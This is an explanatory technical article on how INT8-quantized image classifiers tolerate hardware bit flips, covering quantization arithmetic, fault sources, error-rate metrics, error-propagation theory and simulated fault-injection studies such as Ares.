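# How quantized neural networks tolerate hardware bit flips, and which networks and layers lose accuracy first

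## Bit flips and quantized networks: the basics

A bit flip is an error that changes a binary digit in a computer from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. A single flip in the wrong place can crash an ordinary program or corrupt its result. Neural networks often tolerate flips better because they compute their outputs from sums of many numbers, and one wrong number seldom changes the outcome. How well they tolerate flips depends on the network, where the flip occurs and how the chip stores numbers.

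Many image-classifying networks run in quantized form: the chip stores their numbers as small integers, usually of 8 bits (INT8), instead of 32-bit real numbers. *A White Paper on Neural Network Quantization* (Nagel, Amjad and colleagues, 2021) reports that this reduces memory use by a factor of 4 and the computation needed for matrix multiplication by a factor of 16. Phones, cameras, cars and satellites run such networks with limited power. Some ways to save power or money, such as lowering the supply voltage or leaving out error-correcting code (ECC), also let more flips through. ECC consists of extra stored bits that let a memory detect and repair some flips.

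### What a convolutional classifier computes

A classifier takes in the pixels of an image and produces one score for each class it knows. The class with the highest score is its prediction. Nearly all the work in between consists of one operation, repeated. The network multiplies each of several inputs x by a learned number, a weight w. It adds up the products, adds one more learned number, the bias b, and passes the sum through a simple function f, the activation function:

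y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The result y is an activation, which becomes an input to the next layer. The most common activation function, ReLU, sets negative sums to zero and leaves positive sums unchanged. Engineers call each multiply-and-add step a multiply-accumulate.

In a convolutional layer, the weights form small filters. A filter in the first layer might cover 3 × 3 pixels in three colours, which makes 27 weights. The network slides the filter across the image and computes one sum at each position. The resulting grid, called a feature map or channel, shows where some pattern such as an edge occurs. Other filters produce other channels, and each later layer slides its own filters over all the channels from the layer before. Because the same 27 weights are used at every position, one wrong weight disturbs the whole channel, which contains 50,176 sums for a 224 × 224 image with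 padded borders.

Most networks end with one to three fully connected layers, in which every output depends on every input and the network uses each weight only once per image. Networks may also include pooling and batch normalization between layers. Pooling shrinks a feature map by keeping the largest or average value in each small patch, and batch normalization rescales each channel to a standard spread. In *Efficient Processing of Deep Neural Networks*, Sze, Chen and colleagues (2017) count 25.5 million weights in ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer network, and 3.9 billion multiply-accumulates per image.

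### How INT8 inference stores the numbers

Inference is the running of a network after its training has ended. Jacob, Kligys and colleagues (2017), in *Quantization and Training of Neural Networks for Efficient Integer-Arithmetic-Only Inference*, set out the scheme that much INT8 software still follows. It ties each stored integer q to a real value r by

r = S(q − Z)

Here S is the scale, the real-valued size of one integer step, and Z is the zero point, the integer that represents a real value of zero. All the values in an array can share one scale and one zero point, or each output channel can have its own scale.

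To quantize a real number, the software divides it by the scale S, rounds to the nearest integer, adds the zero point Z and clips the result to what 8 bits can hold. The quantization range is the span of real values that these integers can represent. Nagel and colleagues explain that a small scale gives a narrow range and clips the largest values, while a large scale covers them all but rounds every value more coarsely.

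Quantization conventions differ slightly between systems. Google's *LiteRT 8-bit quantization specification*, for software that runs networks on small devices, gives weights integers from −127 to 127 with the zero point fixed at 0, and activations integers from −128 to 127 with a movable zero point. Moving the zero point lets ReLU outputs, which are never negative, use all the integers instead of half. TensorRT, NVIDIA's inference software, centres both weights and activations on zero (*Working with Quantized Types*).

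Take a weight of 0.052 and a scale of 0.01. Dividing gives 5.2, which rounds to 5, so the chip stores the integer 5 and the network computes with 0.05. Signed integers normally use two's complement, in which the leftmost of the eight bits counts as −128 and the others as 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The integer 5 is therefore 00000101. Each of the eight possible flips has a different effect:

| Place value of the flipped bit | Stored bits | Integer | Real weight |
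|---|---|---|---|
| no flip | 00000101 | 5 | 0.05 |
| 1 (lowest) | 00000100 | 4 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 00000111 | 7 | 0.07 |
| 4 | 00000001 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 8 | 00001101 | 13 | 0.13 |
| 16 | 00010101 | 21 | 0.21 |
| 32 | 00100101 | 37 | 0.37 |
| 64 | 01000101 | 69 | 0.69 |
| −128 (highest) | 10000101 | −123 | −1.23 |

Flipping the lowest bit changes a weight by one step, about as much as coarse rounding. Flipping the highest, the most significant bit (MSB), changes it by 128 steps, half the quantization range, and reverses its sign. For example, −3 becomes 125, and zero becomes −128, a value that Google's scheme never assigns to a weight. Flipping a bit with place value 2ᵏ changes the real value of the weight by S × 2ᵏ, where S is the scale, so the scale matters as much as the bit position. With a scale of 0.001, an MSB flip would change a weight by only 0.128.

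The error then carries through the layer's arithmetic. Suppose the faulty weight is multiplied by an activation with a real value of 2.0, stored with a scale of 0.02 and a zero point of −128. The activation's stored integer is −28, which is 100 steps above the zero point. The correct product is 5 × 100 = 500, and the faulty one is −123 × 100 = −12,300. The chip adds these products in a 32-bit accumulator, a register for running totals. An 8-bit or 16-bit accumulator would overflow, because a filter of 3 × 3 positions and 512 channels sums 4,608 products, each of which can exceed 16,000.

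One step of the accumulator equals the product of the two scales, here 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002. The bias also uses this scale and has 32 bits, so the chip can add it directly. A bias of 0.3 becomes the integer 1,500. Jacob and colleagues give a second reason for the extra width: the network adds each bias to many outputs, so a rounding error in it would shift them all in the same direction. But a flip in one of the upper bits of a bias can change it much more than any flip can change an 8-bit weight.

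Finally, the chip converts the 32-bit total back to 8 bits. If the output has a scale of 0.05, the chip multiplies the total by 0.0002 / 0.05 = 0.004, adds the output's zero point, rounds and clips. Integer-only hardware multiplies by 0.512 in fixed point, then shifts the result right by seven binary places, since 0.512 / 128 = 0.004. The correct product contributed 2 steps to the output, and the faulty one contributes about −49. The effect of this change depends on the rest of the sum. If the total was already well below zero, ReLU turns it into zero with or without the fault, so the flip has no effect and engineers call the fault masked.

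The finished INT8 network usually has no separate batch normalization step. Nagel and colleagues show that batch normalization only multiplies each channel by one constant and adds another, so software can fold the first constant into the neighbouring layer's weights and the second into its bias.

### Where flips come from and how long they last

Charged particles cause some bit flips. Cosmic rays striking the upper atmosphere produce showers of neutrons, and a neutron that hits an atomic nucleus in a chip can release charged fragments. Traces of radioactive material in chip packaging also emit charged particles. The charge these particles free in the chip can flip a bit without damaging the circuit, which works normally once the chip rewrites the bit.

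Other flips come from the circuits themselves. No two transistors on a chip are exactly alike, and Reagen, Gupta and colleagues (2018) point out in *Ares* why these differences affect memory most. Static memory (SRAM), the fast memory on the processor chip, uses smaller devices than the logic around it and has so many cells that some will be unusually weak. In dense main memory (DRAM) and flash, each cell now holds so few electrons that ordinary electrical noise sometimes changes a bit. Weak cells may work at the rated supply voltage but fail below it, and errors become more common as the voltage falls.

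Logic circuits can also suffer timing errors, in which a signal has not arrived when the chip's clock ticks and the circuit captures an old or half-finished value. *Long-Term and Short-Term Transistor Aging in Deep Neural Networks* (Sarmadi, Surabhi and colleagues, 2026) describes how ageing causes these errors. Electrical stress raises a transistor's threshold voltage, the voltage at which it switches on, by about 50 millivolts over ten years. The transistor's delay is roughly proportional to 1/(V − Vₜ), where V is the supply voltage and Vₜ the threshold. If the threshold starts at 0.3 volts, a 50-millivolt rise reduces V − Vₜ by a tenth at a supply of 0.8 volts but by a sixth at 0.6 volts, so an aged chip is more prone to timing errors when it runs at low voltage.

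Manufacturers allow for all this by rating chips at a higher voltage than most of them need. The guardband is the gap between the rated voltage and the lowest voltage that causes no errors. Undervolting means running a chip below its rated voltage to save power.

How long a fault lasts matters a great deal for a neural network. A transient fault vanishes after one use, while a persistent fault stays until the chip rewrites the data or someone replaces the part. Studies do not always separate the two in the same way, because some classify faults by physical cause. Many engineers call every particle strike transient because the strike itself is over in an instant. A strike on a stored activation can spoil the result for one image. But if it changes a stored weight, the classifier processes every later image with the wrong weight until the device reloads the network, so for the classifier the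 fault is persistent.

Stuck-at faults, in which a cell or wire always reads 0 or always reads 1, persist even after the data is reloaded. They cause an error only when the correct bit differs from the stuck value, so if zeros and ones are equally common, about half of the stuck cells cause an error at any time.

The effect of a bit flip also depends on where it occurs. Memory faults affect stored weights, biases or activations, while arithmetic faults affect the circuits that multiply and add, including the small registers that hold numbers between steps. Jonckers, Vinck and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of Single Event Induced Bit Faults in a Deep Neural Network*, describe a typical design, the systolic array, which is a grid of multipliers in which each 8-bit weight stays in place while activations move from left to right and 32-bit partial sums move from top to bottom. A flip in a weight's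 register affects only the sums computed before the next weight arrives. If the chip uses the register four times before then, four outputs are wrong, whereas a flip of the same weight in memory would disturb the entire channel.

Fault injection is the deliberate flipping of bits to see how the output changes. The easiest method is to flip bits of weights or activations in software, with every bit equally likely to flip. Tyagi, Gan and colleagues (2022) argue in *Thales* that real circuits do not spread faults evenly over a network's values. A number that stays in a register for a thousand clock cycles is exposed to particles for ten times as long as one that stays for a hundred. Chips also contain control registers, which hold addresses and settings rather than network values, and a flip in one of these may crash the whole computation.

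### From bit error rate to number of flips

The bit error rate (BER) is the probability that any one bit is wrong. Multiplying it by the number of bits gives the expected number of flips. A network with 25 million INT8 weights, about the size of ResNet-50, holds 200 million weight bits, so at a BER of one in a million, about 200 of them are wrong. If the flips are independent, the count has a standard deviation of about 14 across trials. Roughly one weight in 125,000 contains a flip, and an eighth of the flips, about 25, hit a weight's most significant bit.

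The same rate causes far fewer flips in a small network. LeNet-5, an early network for recognizing handwritten digits, has about 60,000 weights, which occupy 480,000 bits when stored as INT8. At one error in a million bits, the expected number of flips is 0.48, and more than half of all trials would have none. Comparing networks at equal BER therefore gives the larger one hundreds of times as many flips, while comparing them at one flip each doesn't account for the larger one having more bits that could flip. *Mitigating multiple single-event upsets during deep neural network inference using fault-aware training* (2025) plots accuracy against both BER and the number of flips.

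A BER also doesn't measure how often flips occur over time. Radiation engineers measure that in failures in time (FIT), where one FIT is one failure in a billion hours of operation. Tyagi and colleagues assume 600 FIT per megabyte for the registers they study. If 25 megabytes of weights failed at that rate, a device would average one flip about every seven and a half years. Memory run below its normal voltage can have hundreds of wrong bits at once. Experiments with a single flip therefore resemble natural radiation at ground level, while experiments that test a range of BERs resemble low voltage or poor memory.

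### How researchers score the damage

The simplest measure of damage from bit flips is the drop in accuracy (the share of test images the network labels correctly), averaged over many random patterns of flips. Even a badly damaged network labels some images correctly by chance, so accuracy falls only to about 10% with ten equally common classes, or 0.1% with a thousand.

Another measure is the share of flips that change a prediction. A silent data corruption is a wrong result that raises no error signal. Li, Hari and colleagues (2025) grade these corruptions by severity in *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep-Learning Neural Networks Accelerators and Applications*. In the mildest grade, the network's top class differs from the one it picks without a fault. In a stricter grade, the new top class is not among the five that the network ranks highest without a fault. Jonckers and colleagues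 divide flips into those that leave the output unchanged, those that change the scores but not the chosen class (non-critical), and those that change the class (critical).

These shares do not translate directly into accuracy. If the fault-free network mistakes a cat for a dog and a flip changes the answer to fox, the prediction changes but accuracy does not. If the flip changes the answer to cat, accuracy goes up. *HarDNN* (2020) avoids this problem by comparing each faulty prediction with the dataset's label, but an image that the network always gets wrong then counts against it even when the flip did nothing. *Fault injection analysis of Real NVP normalising flow model* (2025), which studies satellite anomaly detection rather than image classifiers, reports two rates for this reason, one over a fixed set of correctly classified samples for all models and one over a set specific to each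 model.

Reagen and colleagues use a threshold, the highest bit error rate (BER) at which classification error does not rise. Engineers can apply this threshold directly when they choose a memory or a voltage. However, it depends on the size of the test set, since a test on 10,000 images cannot detect a loss smaller than 0.01 percentage points. It also does not show how steeply accuracy falls beyond the threshold.

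The choice among these measures can change which network ranks as more tolerant of bit flips. If one network falls from 95% accuracy to 86% and another from 70% to 62%, the first loses more points (9 against 8), but the second loses a larger share of its original accuracy (11% against 9%). The ranking can also depend on whether the mean, median or worst case is used. Suppose two ten-class networks both start at 90%. In the first, one flip in a thousand reduces accuracy to chance (10%) and the rest are harmless. In the second, every flip lowers accuracy by 0.1 points. The first has a slightly smaller mean loss per flip (0.08 points against 0.1) and a median loss of zero, but its worst-case loss is far larger (80 points against 0.1). If a thousand independent flips hit the first network at once, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them is the kind that reduces accuracy to chance.

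Tyagi and colleagues also distinguish between how often a device fails and how accurate the network remains after a fault. They measure the second by averaging accuracy over all possible faults, weighting each fault by its probability on the actual hardware. A chip that rarely has faults can still score badly on this measure if those faults greatly reduce accuracy.

### Random flips and chosen flips

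All these measures assume that bits flip at random, but an attacker can target specific bits. In a Rowhammer attack, a program repeatedly reads certain rows of DRAM until bits in neighbouring rows flip, and with careful preparation it can get another program's data placed in those neighbouring rows. Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues (2026), in *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters*, describe how most earlier attacks select their targets. The attacker uses the exact weights and some test images to calculate which single bit would increase the network's error most, flips it, and repeats the search.

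Random bit flips hit each part of a network in proportion to the number of bits it occupies, and weights occupy nearly all of them. Most random flips change a low or middle bit of an ordinary weight, whereas an attacker targets the few bits that matter most to accuracy. A network that withstands thousands of random flips may therefore fail after a handful of chosen ones, so the number of chosen flips needed to ruin a network can't be used to estimate how many random flips it can tolerate.

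## Theory: what the arithmetic predicts

A flip changes a stored integer by the place value of the flipped bit, so the average damage to a neuron's output can be calculated by arithmetic alone. Bacellar, Chemudupati and colleagues calculate this damage for several number formats in *From Arithmetic to Logic* (2026). They assume that every stored bit flips independently with the same probability p, which is therefore the bit error rate (BER).

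### The expected error of one neuron

Bacellar and colleagues analyze a neuron that computes y = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ from n correct inputs x and n weights w, each a B-bit two's-complement integer. Its output becomes y′ when some of the weight bits flip. The researchers average the squared error, (y′ − y)², because errors above and below the correct value would cancel in a plain average.

Start with a single bit of place value V. It flips with probability p, and the flip adds V to the weight if the bit was 0 or subtracts V if it was 1. The change therefore has a mean of pV or −pV and a variance of p(1 − p)V². Variances of independent changes add up, so the variance of the whole weight is p(1 − p) times the sum of the squared place values, 1 + 4 + 16 + … + 4ᴮ⁻¹, which equals (4ᴮ − 1)/3. The means also add up. They come to −p(1 + 2w), because the place values of a two's-complement integer sum to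 −1. The neuron multiplies each weight's error by the matching input, which gives the theorem:

E[(y′ − y)²] = p(1 − p) × (4ᴮ − 1)/3 × Σxᵢ² + p² × (Σxᵢ(1 + 2wᵢ))²

E is the average over all patterns of flips, and Σ is a sum over the n inputs. The p(1 − p) term measures how widely the faulty outputs scatter, and the p² term measures how far their average lies from the correct output.

For 8-bit weights, the sum of the squared bit values, (4ᴮ − 1)/3 with B = 8, is 21,845. The most significant bit contributes 16,384, or 75%, and the top two bits contribute about 94%. The bottom four bits contribute 85, less than 0.5%.

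At low error rates the p² term hardly matters. Since |1 + 2w| is at most 255, the p² term is at most about 3pn times the other term. For a neuron with 4,608 weights and a BER of one in a million, it adds at most 1.4%.

The average also doesn't show how rarely flips occur. Suppose a neuron has 576 INT8 weights with a scale of 0.01, and its inputs have a typical size of 1. At a BER of one in a million, the expected squared error is about 0.0013. But the neuron's 4,608 weight bits contain a flip in fewer than one trial in 200. In those trials the typical error is about 0.5, and in all the others the error is zero.

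### Why floating-point numbers are more fragile

A floating-point number consists of a sign, a fraction called the mantissa, and an exponent that sets a power of two. *RangeGuard* (Ko, Yeon and colleagues, 2026) calculates the effect of each kind of flip in BF16, a 16-bit format common in AI hardware. Flipping the sign bit changes a number by twice its own size, and flipping a mantissa bit changes it by at most half. Flipping an exponent bit with place value 2ʲ multiplies or divides the number by 2 to the power 2ʲ. The top exponent bit has a place value of 128, so flipping it from 0 to 1 turns 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸. Flipping it from 1 to 0 shrinks a number almost to zero, so the error is no larger than the number itself. Most weights are smaller than 1 in magnitude and therefore have a 0 in the top exponent bit, so a flip there usually causes the much larger error.

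Formats with fewer exponent bits limit the damage a bit flip can do. The table combines this rule with the exponent widths and dynamic ranges in *8-bit Numerical Formats for Deep Neural Networks* (2022).

| Format | Exponent bits | Largest value divided by smallest | Growth when the top exponent bit flips from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 8 | 2 × 10⁸³ | 3 × 10³⁸ times |
| BF16 | 8 | 4 × 10⁷⁸ | 3 × 10³⁸ times |
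| FP16 | 5 | 10¹² | 65,536 times |
| 8-bit float, 2 mantissa bits | 5 | 7 × 10⁹ | 65,536 times |
| 8-bit float, 3 mantissa bits | 4 | 2 × 10⁵ | 256 times |

A bit flip can change an INT8 weight by at most half its quantization range, so it cannot cause a comparable failure. Bacellar and colleagues therefore rank the formats, from most to least tolerant, as binary weights, plain integers, integers with a shared scale and zero point, and floating point. Integers with a shared scale rank below plain ones because a flip in the scale or zero point alters every weight in the layer, though few of the layer's bits store these two values. Their floating-point formula leaves out flips that produce infinity or an invalid number, so if anything it underestimates the danger.

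In floating point, ResNet-50's accuracy starts to collapse at roughly the BER where a flip in the top exponent bit of at least one weight becomes likely. The network has 25.5 million weights, so the expected number with that bit flipped is 0.03 at a BER of 10⁻⁹, 0.3 at 10⁻⁸ and 3 at 10⁻⁷. Ko and colleagues injected flips into the weights and activations of a BF16 ResNet-50, with 100 trials at each rate. Accuracy was essentially unchanged up to 10⁻⁹, some trials collapsed at 10⁻⁸, and most fell to nearly zero at 10⁻⁷.

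Exponent width does not explain every difference between formats. *MPGemmFI* (2023) injected one, two or four flips at a time into five models and found BF16 less resilient than FP16 by a factor of 3.97 on average. BF16 was also less resilient than TF32, by a factor of 3.11, although both have eight exponent bits.

### Does lower precision help?

Bacellar and colleagues conclude that lower precision makes a network safer. Their formula seems to agree, since the sum of squared place values falls from 21,845 with 8 bits to 85 with 4. However, those sums count integer steps, and a 4-bit step is 16 times as wide as an 8-bit step if both formats cover the same range of real values. Call the width of that range R. The scale is then S = R/2ᴮ, and for small p the expected squared error of one weight, in real units, is

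p × S² × (4ᴮ − 1)/3 = p × R²/3 × (1 − 1/4ᴮ)

With 8 bits, the expected squared error is p × R² × 21,845/65,536, or 0.3333pR². With 4 bits, it is p × R² × 85/256, or 0.3320pR². Going from 8 bits to 4 reduces the error by only 0.4%, because the four bits removed contributed almost none of it and a flip in the most significant bit still moves the weight by half the range.

Huang, Xue and colleagues (2022), in *Statistical Modeling of Soft Error Influence on Neural Networks*, reach the same result for 8 and 16 bits. On average, a random flip does less damage in a 16-bit number than in an 8-bit one, by a factor of √2, but at equal BER there are twice as many flips, and the two effects cancel. They tested this by injecting flips at a BER of 10⁻⁶ into two common image classifiers, VGG-11 and ResNet-18. With the same range at both precisions, the output error was about the same. When they widened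 the range, the error grew almost in proportion. Accuracy began to fall near a BER of 10⁻⁷ in one earlier simulation and 10⁻⁵ in another, a difference they attribute mainly to quantization settings.

The arithmetic also agrees closely with two signal-to-noise ratios reported in *Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness* (2021). Rounding to steps of size S leaves a mean squared error of S²/12. In an 8-bit network, flips at a BER of 1% should leave 0.01 × 21,845 × S², about 2,620 times as much. The paper reports a ratio of 33.6 decibels with rounding alone and −0.65 decibels with 1% of the bits wrong, which corresponds to a factor of about 2,660.

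The paper also compares 8-bit and 4-bit networks whose weights were kept between −0.1 and 0.1 during training. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, a 1% bit error rate raised the test error from 4.8% to 8.9% with 8 bits and from 5.3% to 10.6% with 4 bits. Lower precision did not help in this comparison, and Yayla and Kumar (2026) likewise warn in *MCEL* that fewer bits do not necessarily make a network more tolerant.

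If low precision does help, the benefit must come mainly from a range that is narrower relative to typical weights. Software can narrow the range as a side effect of choosing the one that minimizes rounding error. Suppose the weights follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. With many bits, the range can include rare large weights while the steps stay small, but with few bits the software has to clip those weights to keep the steps small.

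| Bits per weight | Range with the least rounding error | Expected squared error per weight |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 7.9σ | 21pσ² |
| 4 | 5.4σ | 9.5pσ² |
| 2 | 4.0σ | 5pσ² |
| 1 (weights of −σ or σ) | 2σ | 4pσ² |

In the binary case, every flip reverses a weight's sign and changes it by 2σ. This is the smallest error in the table, even though a binary weight's only bit is its MSB. If the software instead sets the range to cover the largest weight, R stays the same at every precision and the advantage of fewer bits disappears. Shrinking all the weights together doesn't help either, because the errors shrink in the same proportion.

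A wider numeric range can make bit flips more harmful even when the number of bits stays the same. *Understanding Error Propagation in DNN Accelerators and Applications* (Li et al., 2017) compared two 32-bit fixed-point formats, one covering about ±2 million and the other ±32. With the wide format, single flips in the arithmetic circuits changed the top class of AlexNet, an early image classifier, in 7.19% of trials, 240 times the share with the narrow format. A 16-bit format that also covered ±32 gave AlexNet the same estimated failure rate as the narrow 32-bit format. In ConvNet, a much smaller network, the 16-bit format halved the failure rate, so the number of bits can also matter.

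By contrast, *Entropy-Based Modeling for Estimating Soft Errors Impact on Binarized Neural Network Inference* (2020) found that a network with 1-bit weights and activations was more vulnerable than one with 2-bit weights and activations. Its experiments count accumulated upsets instead of setting a rate per bit, so at equal counts the smaller format has a larger share of its bits wrong. The fixed-range formula also predicts that a flip does more damage in a smaller format. A random flip in a 4-bit weight causes twice the squared error of one in an 8-bit weight, because a quarter of the flips hit the most significant bit instead of an eighth.

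Bacellar and colleagues tested their ranking on tasks from MLPerf Tiny, a benchmark suite for small devices, and on related image sets. Floating-point networks collapsed at a BER of about 10⁻⁵, binary networks kept usable accuracy up to about 10⁻³, and the integer formats fell in between. The gap between floating point and integers agrees with the theory. The ordering among the integer formats is weaker evidence that precision itself matters, because the experiment did not vary bit width and range separately.

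### How far one fault reaches

Each weight and activation in a convolutional layer contributes to many outputs, and Huang and colleagues count how many a single fault disturbs. With H × H output maps and K × K filters, a wrong weight disturbs all H² values in one output channel, while a wrong activation disturbs K² positions in every output channel.

| Layer | Outputs disturbed by one weight | Outputs disturbed by one activation |
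|---|---|---|
| Early: 112 × 112 maps, 3 × 3 filters, 64 output channels | 12,544 | 576 |
| Late: 14 × 14 maps, 3 × 3 filters, 256 output channels | 196 | 2,304 |

A weight flip reaches 22 times as many outputs as an activation flip in the early layer, but about a twelfth as many in the late layer.

At equal BER, though, the difference in the number of flips offsets the difference in their reach. If the early layer also has 64 input channels, it contains 36,864 weights and reads 802,816 activations. Multiplying each count by the reach of one fault gives about 462 million in both cases, because both totals equal the layer's number of multiply-accumulates, each of which uses one weight and one activation. Equal error rates in weights and activations therefore corrupt the same number of multiplications on average. Any gap that experiments find between weight and activation errors must come from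 how large the errors are, how they combine and how long they last.

Weight errors and activation errors combine differently. After a ReLU, activations are never negative, so an error in a weight shifts every output in its channel in the same direction or leaves it unchanged. An error in an activation raises some outputs and lowers others, because it is multiplied by both positive and negative weights.

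### What happens over many layers

An error in one layer becomes an input error in the next. Bacellar and colleagues describe this with a gain λ, the factor by which a layer enlarges or shrinks the error it receives, and a quantity ν, the squared error that flips in the layer itself add. If e² is the squared error after a layer, then

e² after layer l = λ² × (e² after layer l − 1) + ν

After L layers, the total is ν(1 − λ²ᴸ)/(1 − λ²), or Lν if the gain λ is exactly 1. With a gain of 0.9, the total levels off at about 5.3ν as depth increases. After 50 layers, it reaches 50ν with a gain of 1 and about 66,000ν with a gain of 1.1.

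The prediction for deep networks therefore depends on the gain, the factor by which each layer multiplies an error, which the theory does not supply. Huang and colleagues argue that the correct signal and the error pass through the same weights and grow by the same factor, so the error stays constant relative to the signal. When they injected flips into different layers of VGG-11 and ResNet-18, the relative error varied only a little through the later layers. The relative gain is then close to 1, and depth does not amplify any single fault. A deeper network still accumulates more error if every layer has its own faults, because their squared contributions add up.

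Li and colleagues (2017) also found gains near or below 1. After a fault in the first layer, the distance between faulty and correct activations stayed roughly constant through the layers of two networks without normalization layers. In AlexNet and the similar CaffeNet, it fell sharply by the second layer. Both use local response normalization, which shrinks outliers by scaling an activation down when it and its neighbours are large. Batch normalization in a finished INT8 network multiplies by constants fixed in training, so it does not shrink outliers in this way.

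Bacellar and colleagues' networks became less tolerant of bit flips as depth rose from one layer to six. They interpret this as errors growing from layer to layer, but deeper networks also have more bits that can flip. If each layer has 256 neurons, like the single layer in their baseline, the six-layer network for MNIST (handwritten digits) has 2.6 times as many weights as the one-layer network, and so 2.6 times as many flips at the same BER.

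### Fan-in, sparsity and activation functions

If a neuron has n inputs (its fan-in), the theorem's scatter term grows in proportion to n and its p² term can grow with n², so Bacellar and colleagues infer that wide layers are at a disadvantage. At low error rates, however, the p² term is tiny, and the correct output also varies more in wide layers. If the weights average zero and have standard deviation σ, the squared error divided by the variance of the correct output is then about pR²/(3σ²), whatever the fan-in.

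In their width experiment, at a BER of 10⁻⁵ on MNIST, a network with 1,024 hidden neurons lost nearly 40% accuracy, while one with 64 remained robust. Both were FP32 networks with 784 input pixels and ten outputs. The wide one has about 26 million weight and bias bits, so it receives about 260 flips, while the narrow one has 1.6 million and receives about 16. On average, 8 of the flips in the wide network hit a top exponent bit, compared with 0.5 in the narrow one. That difference alone could explain the result, without any effect of fan-in on the individual neuron.

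Sparse inputs should help because a zero input cancels any error in its weight. If only k of the n inputs are nonzero, k replaces n in the formula. The corresponding experiment did not test this prediction, because it removed weights and did not change how many inputs were zero. Networks with at least 90% of their weights removed tolerated more flips than dense ones, even after accounting for the extra storage that sparse formats need. This supports pruning as a protection.

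Activation functions differ in how much of an error they let through. When the sum is already positive, ReLU passes a positive error in full. It limits a negative error to the size of the correct output, because the result cannot fall below zero. A step function, which outputs only 0 or 1, removes any error that does not push the sum across its threshold. In Bacellar and colleagues' tests, networks with ReLU failed first and those with step-like functions failed last. These too were FP32 networks, where an upper limit on the output matters most because one flip can produce a value of 10³⁸. An INT8 network already has such a limit, since it clips each layer's output to the quantization range.

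All these architecture tests used small, fully connected networks to limit computation, with about 100 trials per error rate. They varied width, depth, activation function and sparsity only in floating point, so they don't check the predictions for INT8 convolutional networks.

Bacellar and colleagues tested an extreme case of these trends, networks built from lookup tables. Each neuron reads K binary inputs and returns one stored bit from a table of 2ᴷ, so a flipped bit in a six-input table changes the output for only one of 64 input patterns. These networks lost 2% accuracy at a BER of 10% and 8% at a BER of 20%, where convolutional networks with floating-point or binary weights did no better than chance. The comparison did not include an INT8 network. The lookup-table model for MNIST is also smaller, at 6 KiB compared with 199 KiB for the fully connected INT8 model, so it has about a thirtieth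 as many flips at the same BER.

### From output error to a wrong label

A classifier picks the class with the highest score, so an output error matters only if it changes which class that is. Yayla and Kumar define the margin as the gap between the highest score and the runner-up. A fault that reduces the margin to zero or below changes the label. An image with a large margin can withstand errors that would change the label of a borderline image.

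Huang and colleagues use this to estimate accuracy, assuming that the output errors follow a bell curve because each is the sum of many small effects. They divide the typical error by the spread of the correct outputs to get a relative error r. With two classes, the probability of keeping the correct label is ½ + ½ erf(1/r), where erf is the standard error function. This gives 99.8% when the typical error is half the spread, 92% when they are equal and 76% when the typical error is twice the spread.

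With more classes, there are more wrong answers that could outscore the correct one, so accuracy should fall sooner. Huang and colleagues confirmed this by restricting the same network to between 2 and 1,000 classes. Their full formula closely matched 10,000 faulty runs on a single image, but was less accurate across 10,000 different images, whose margins vary. For those, they used an S-shaped curve fitted to a few measurements.

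Squared error can also make the damage look worse than it is. At a BER of 1%, *Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness* measured −0.65 decibels, which means the errors in the weights carry more power than the weights themselves. The network still labelled 68% of the test images correctly. Most of the squared error comes from the small share of weights with a flipped upper bit. The network also uses group normalization, which recalculates its scaling for each image and can offset part of the error.

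### When flips are not independent

Bacellar and colleagues call the assumption that bits flip independently a first approximation, suited to isolated upsets or to memory that stores unrelated data in neighbouring cells. But many physical faults affect groups of bits. In the DRAM faults that Ko and colleagues describe, a defective local wordline can corrupt up to 16 neighbouring bits, and a defective local wordline driver can corrupt 32, or four adjacent INT8 weights.

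Grouping bit flips in one weight can reduce the damage or increase it. If a fault replaces all eight bits of a weight near zero with random ones, four of them flip on average, and the expected squared error is about 5,460 steps squared. Four flips in four different weights would cause twice as much total squared error, because flips within one weight partly cancel.

Faults are harmful when they hit the same bit position in many weights. If a fault turns the sign bit of 16 positive weights in one filter from 0 to 1, each weight drops by 128 steps. If every input is 1, the filter's output drops by 2,048. Sixteen changes of the same size in random directions would typically add up to only 512. *Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness* reports results for a low-voltage memory chip with this kind of pattern, where errors lined up along columns and most flips were from 0 to 1. A network trained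 to withstand random flips had a test error of 7.3% when 1.08% of that chip's bits were wrong. On another chip, whose errors were close to independent, the same network had a similar test error (7.6%) only when 2.75% of the bits were wrong.

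## Simulated flips across all weights: which networks fail first

The easiest way to test these predictions is to flip bits in software. The researcher takes a trained, quantized network, chooses a BER, flips each stored weight bit with that probability and runs the test set on the damaged copy. The researcher then restores the weights and repeats the test with new random flips, enough times to get a reliable average accuracy. Repeating this at other BERs gives a curve of accuracy against BER.

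The number of bit-flip patterns tested matters more than the number of test images. The network is run on every image with the same corrupted weights, so even 10,000 images give only one sample of the damage. If one pattern in 20 ruins a network, an experiment with ten patterns has a 60% chance of including none of the ruinous ones. With 100 patterns, that chance drops below 1%.

### Six networks in Ares

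Reagen and colleagues carried out the first large study of this kind in 2018 with Ares, a software framework they built for it. Ares flips the weight bits before the run starts, so the damaged network runs at full speed on an ordinary graphics processor. They tested five image classifiers and one network that recognizes spoken digits. Two of the classifiers were trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

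| Network | Task | Layers | Weights | Error without faults | Fewest bits per weight without loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNetFC | Handwritten digits | 3 | 0.27 million | 1.68% | 8 |
| LeNetCNN | Handwritten digits | 4 | 0.6 million | 0.9% | 10 |
| CF-VGG | CIFAR-10 | 12 | 7.9 million | 10.17% | 12 |
| VGG16 | ImageNet | 16 | 135 million | 35% | 12 |
| ResNet50 | ImageNet | 54 | 25 million | 31% | 16 |
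| TiGRU | Spoken digits | 3 | 10 million | 3.6% | 14 |

Ares uses fixed-point numbers, which have a set number of bits before the binary point and the rest after it, whereas INT8 software fits a scale to each layer's weights. Reagen and colleagues ran every network in a common 16-bit format with three bits before the point, which covers about −4 to 4. They also ran five of the networks in tighter, network-specific formats with two bits before the point, which cover about −2 to 2. ResNet50 has no tighter format because it needs all 16 bits.

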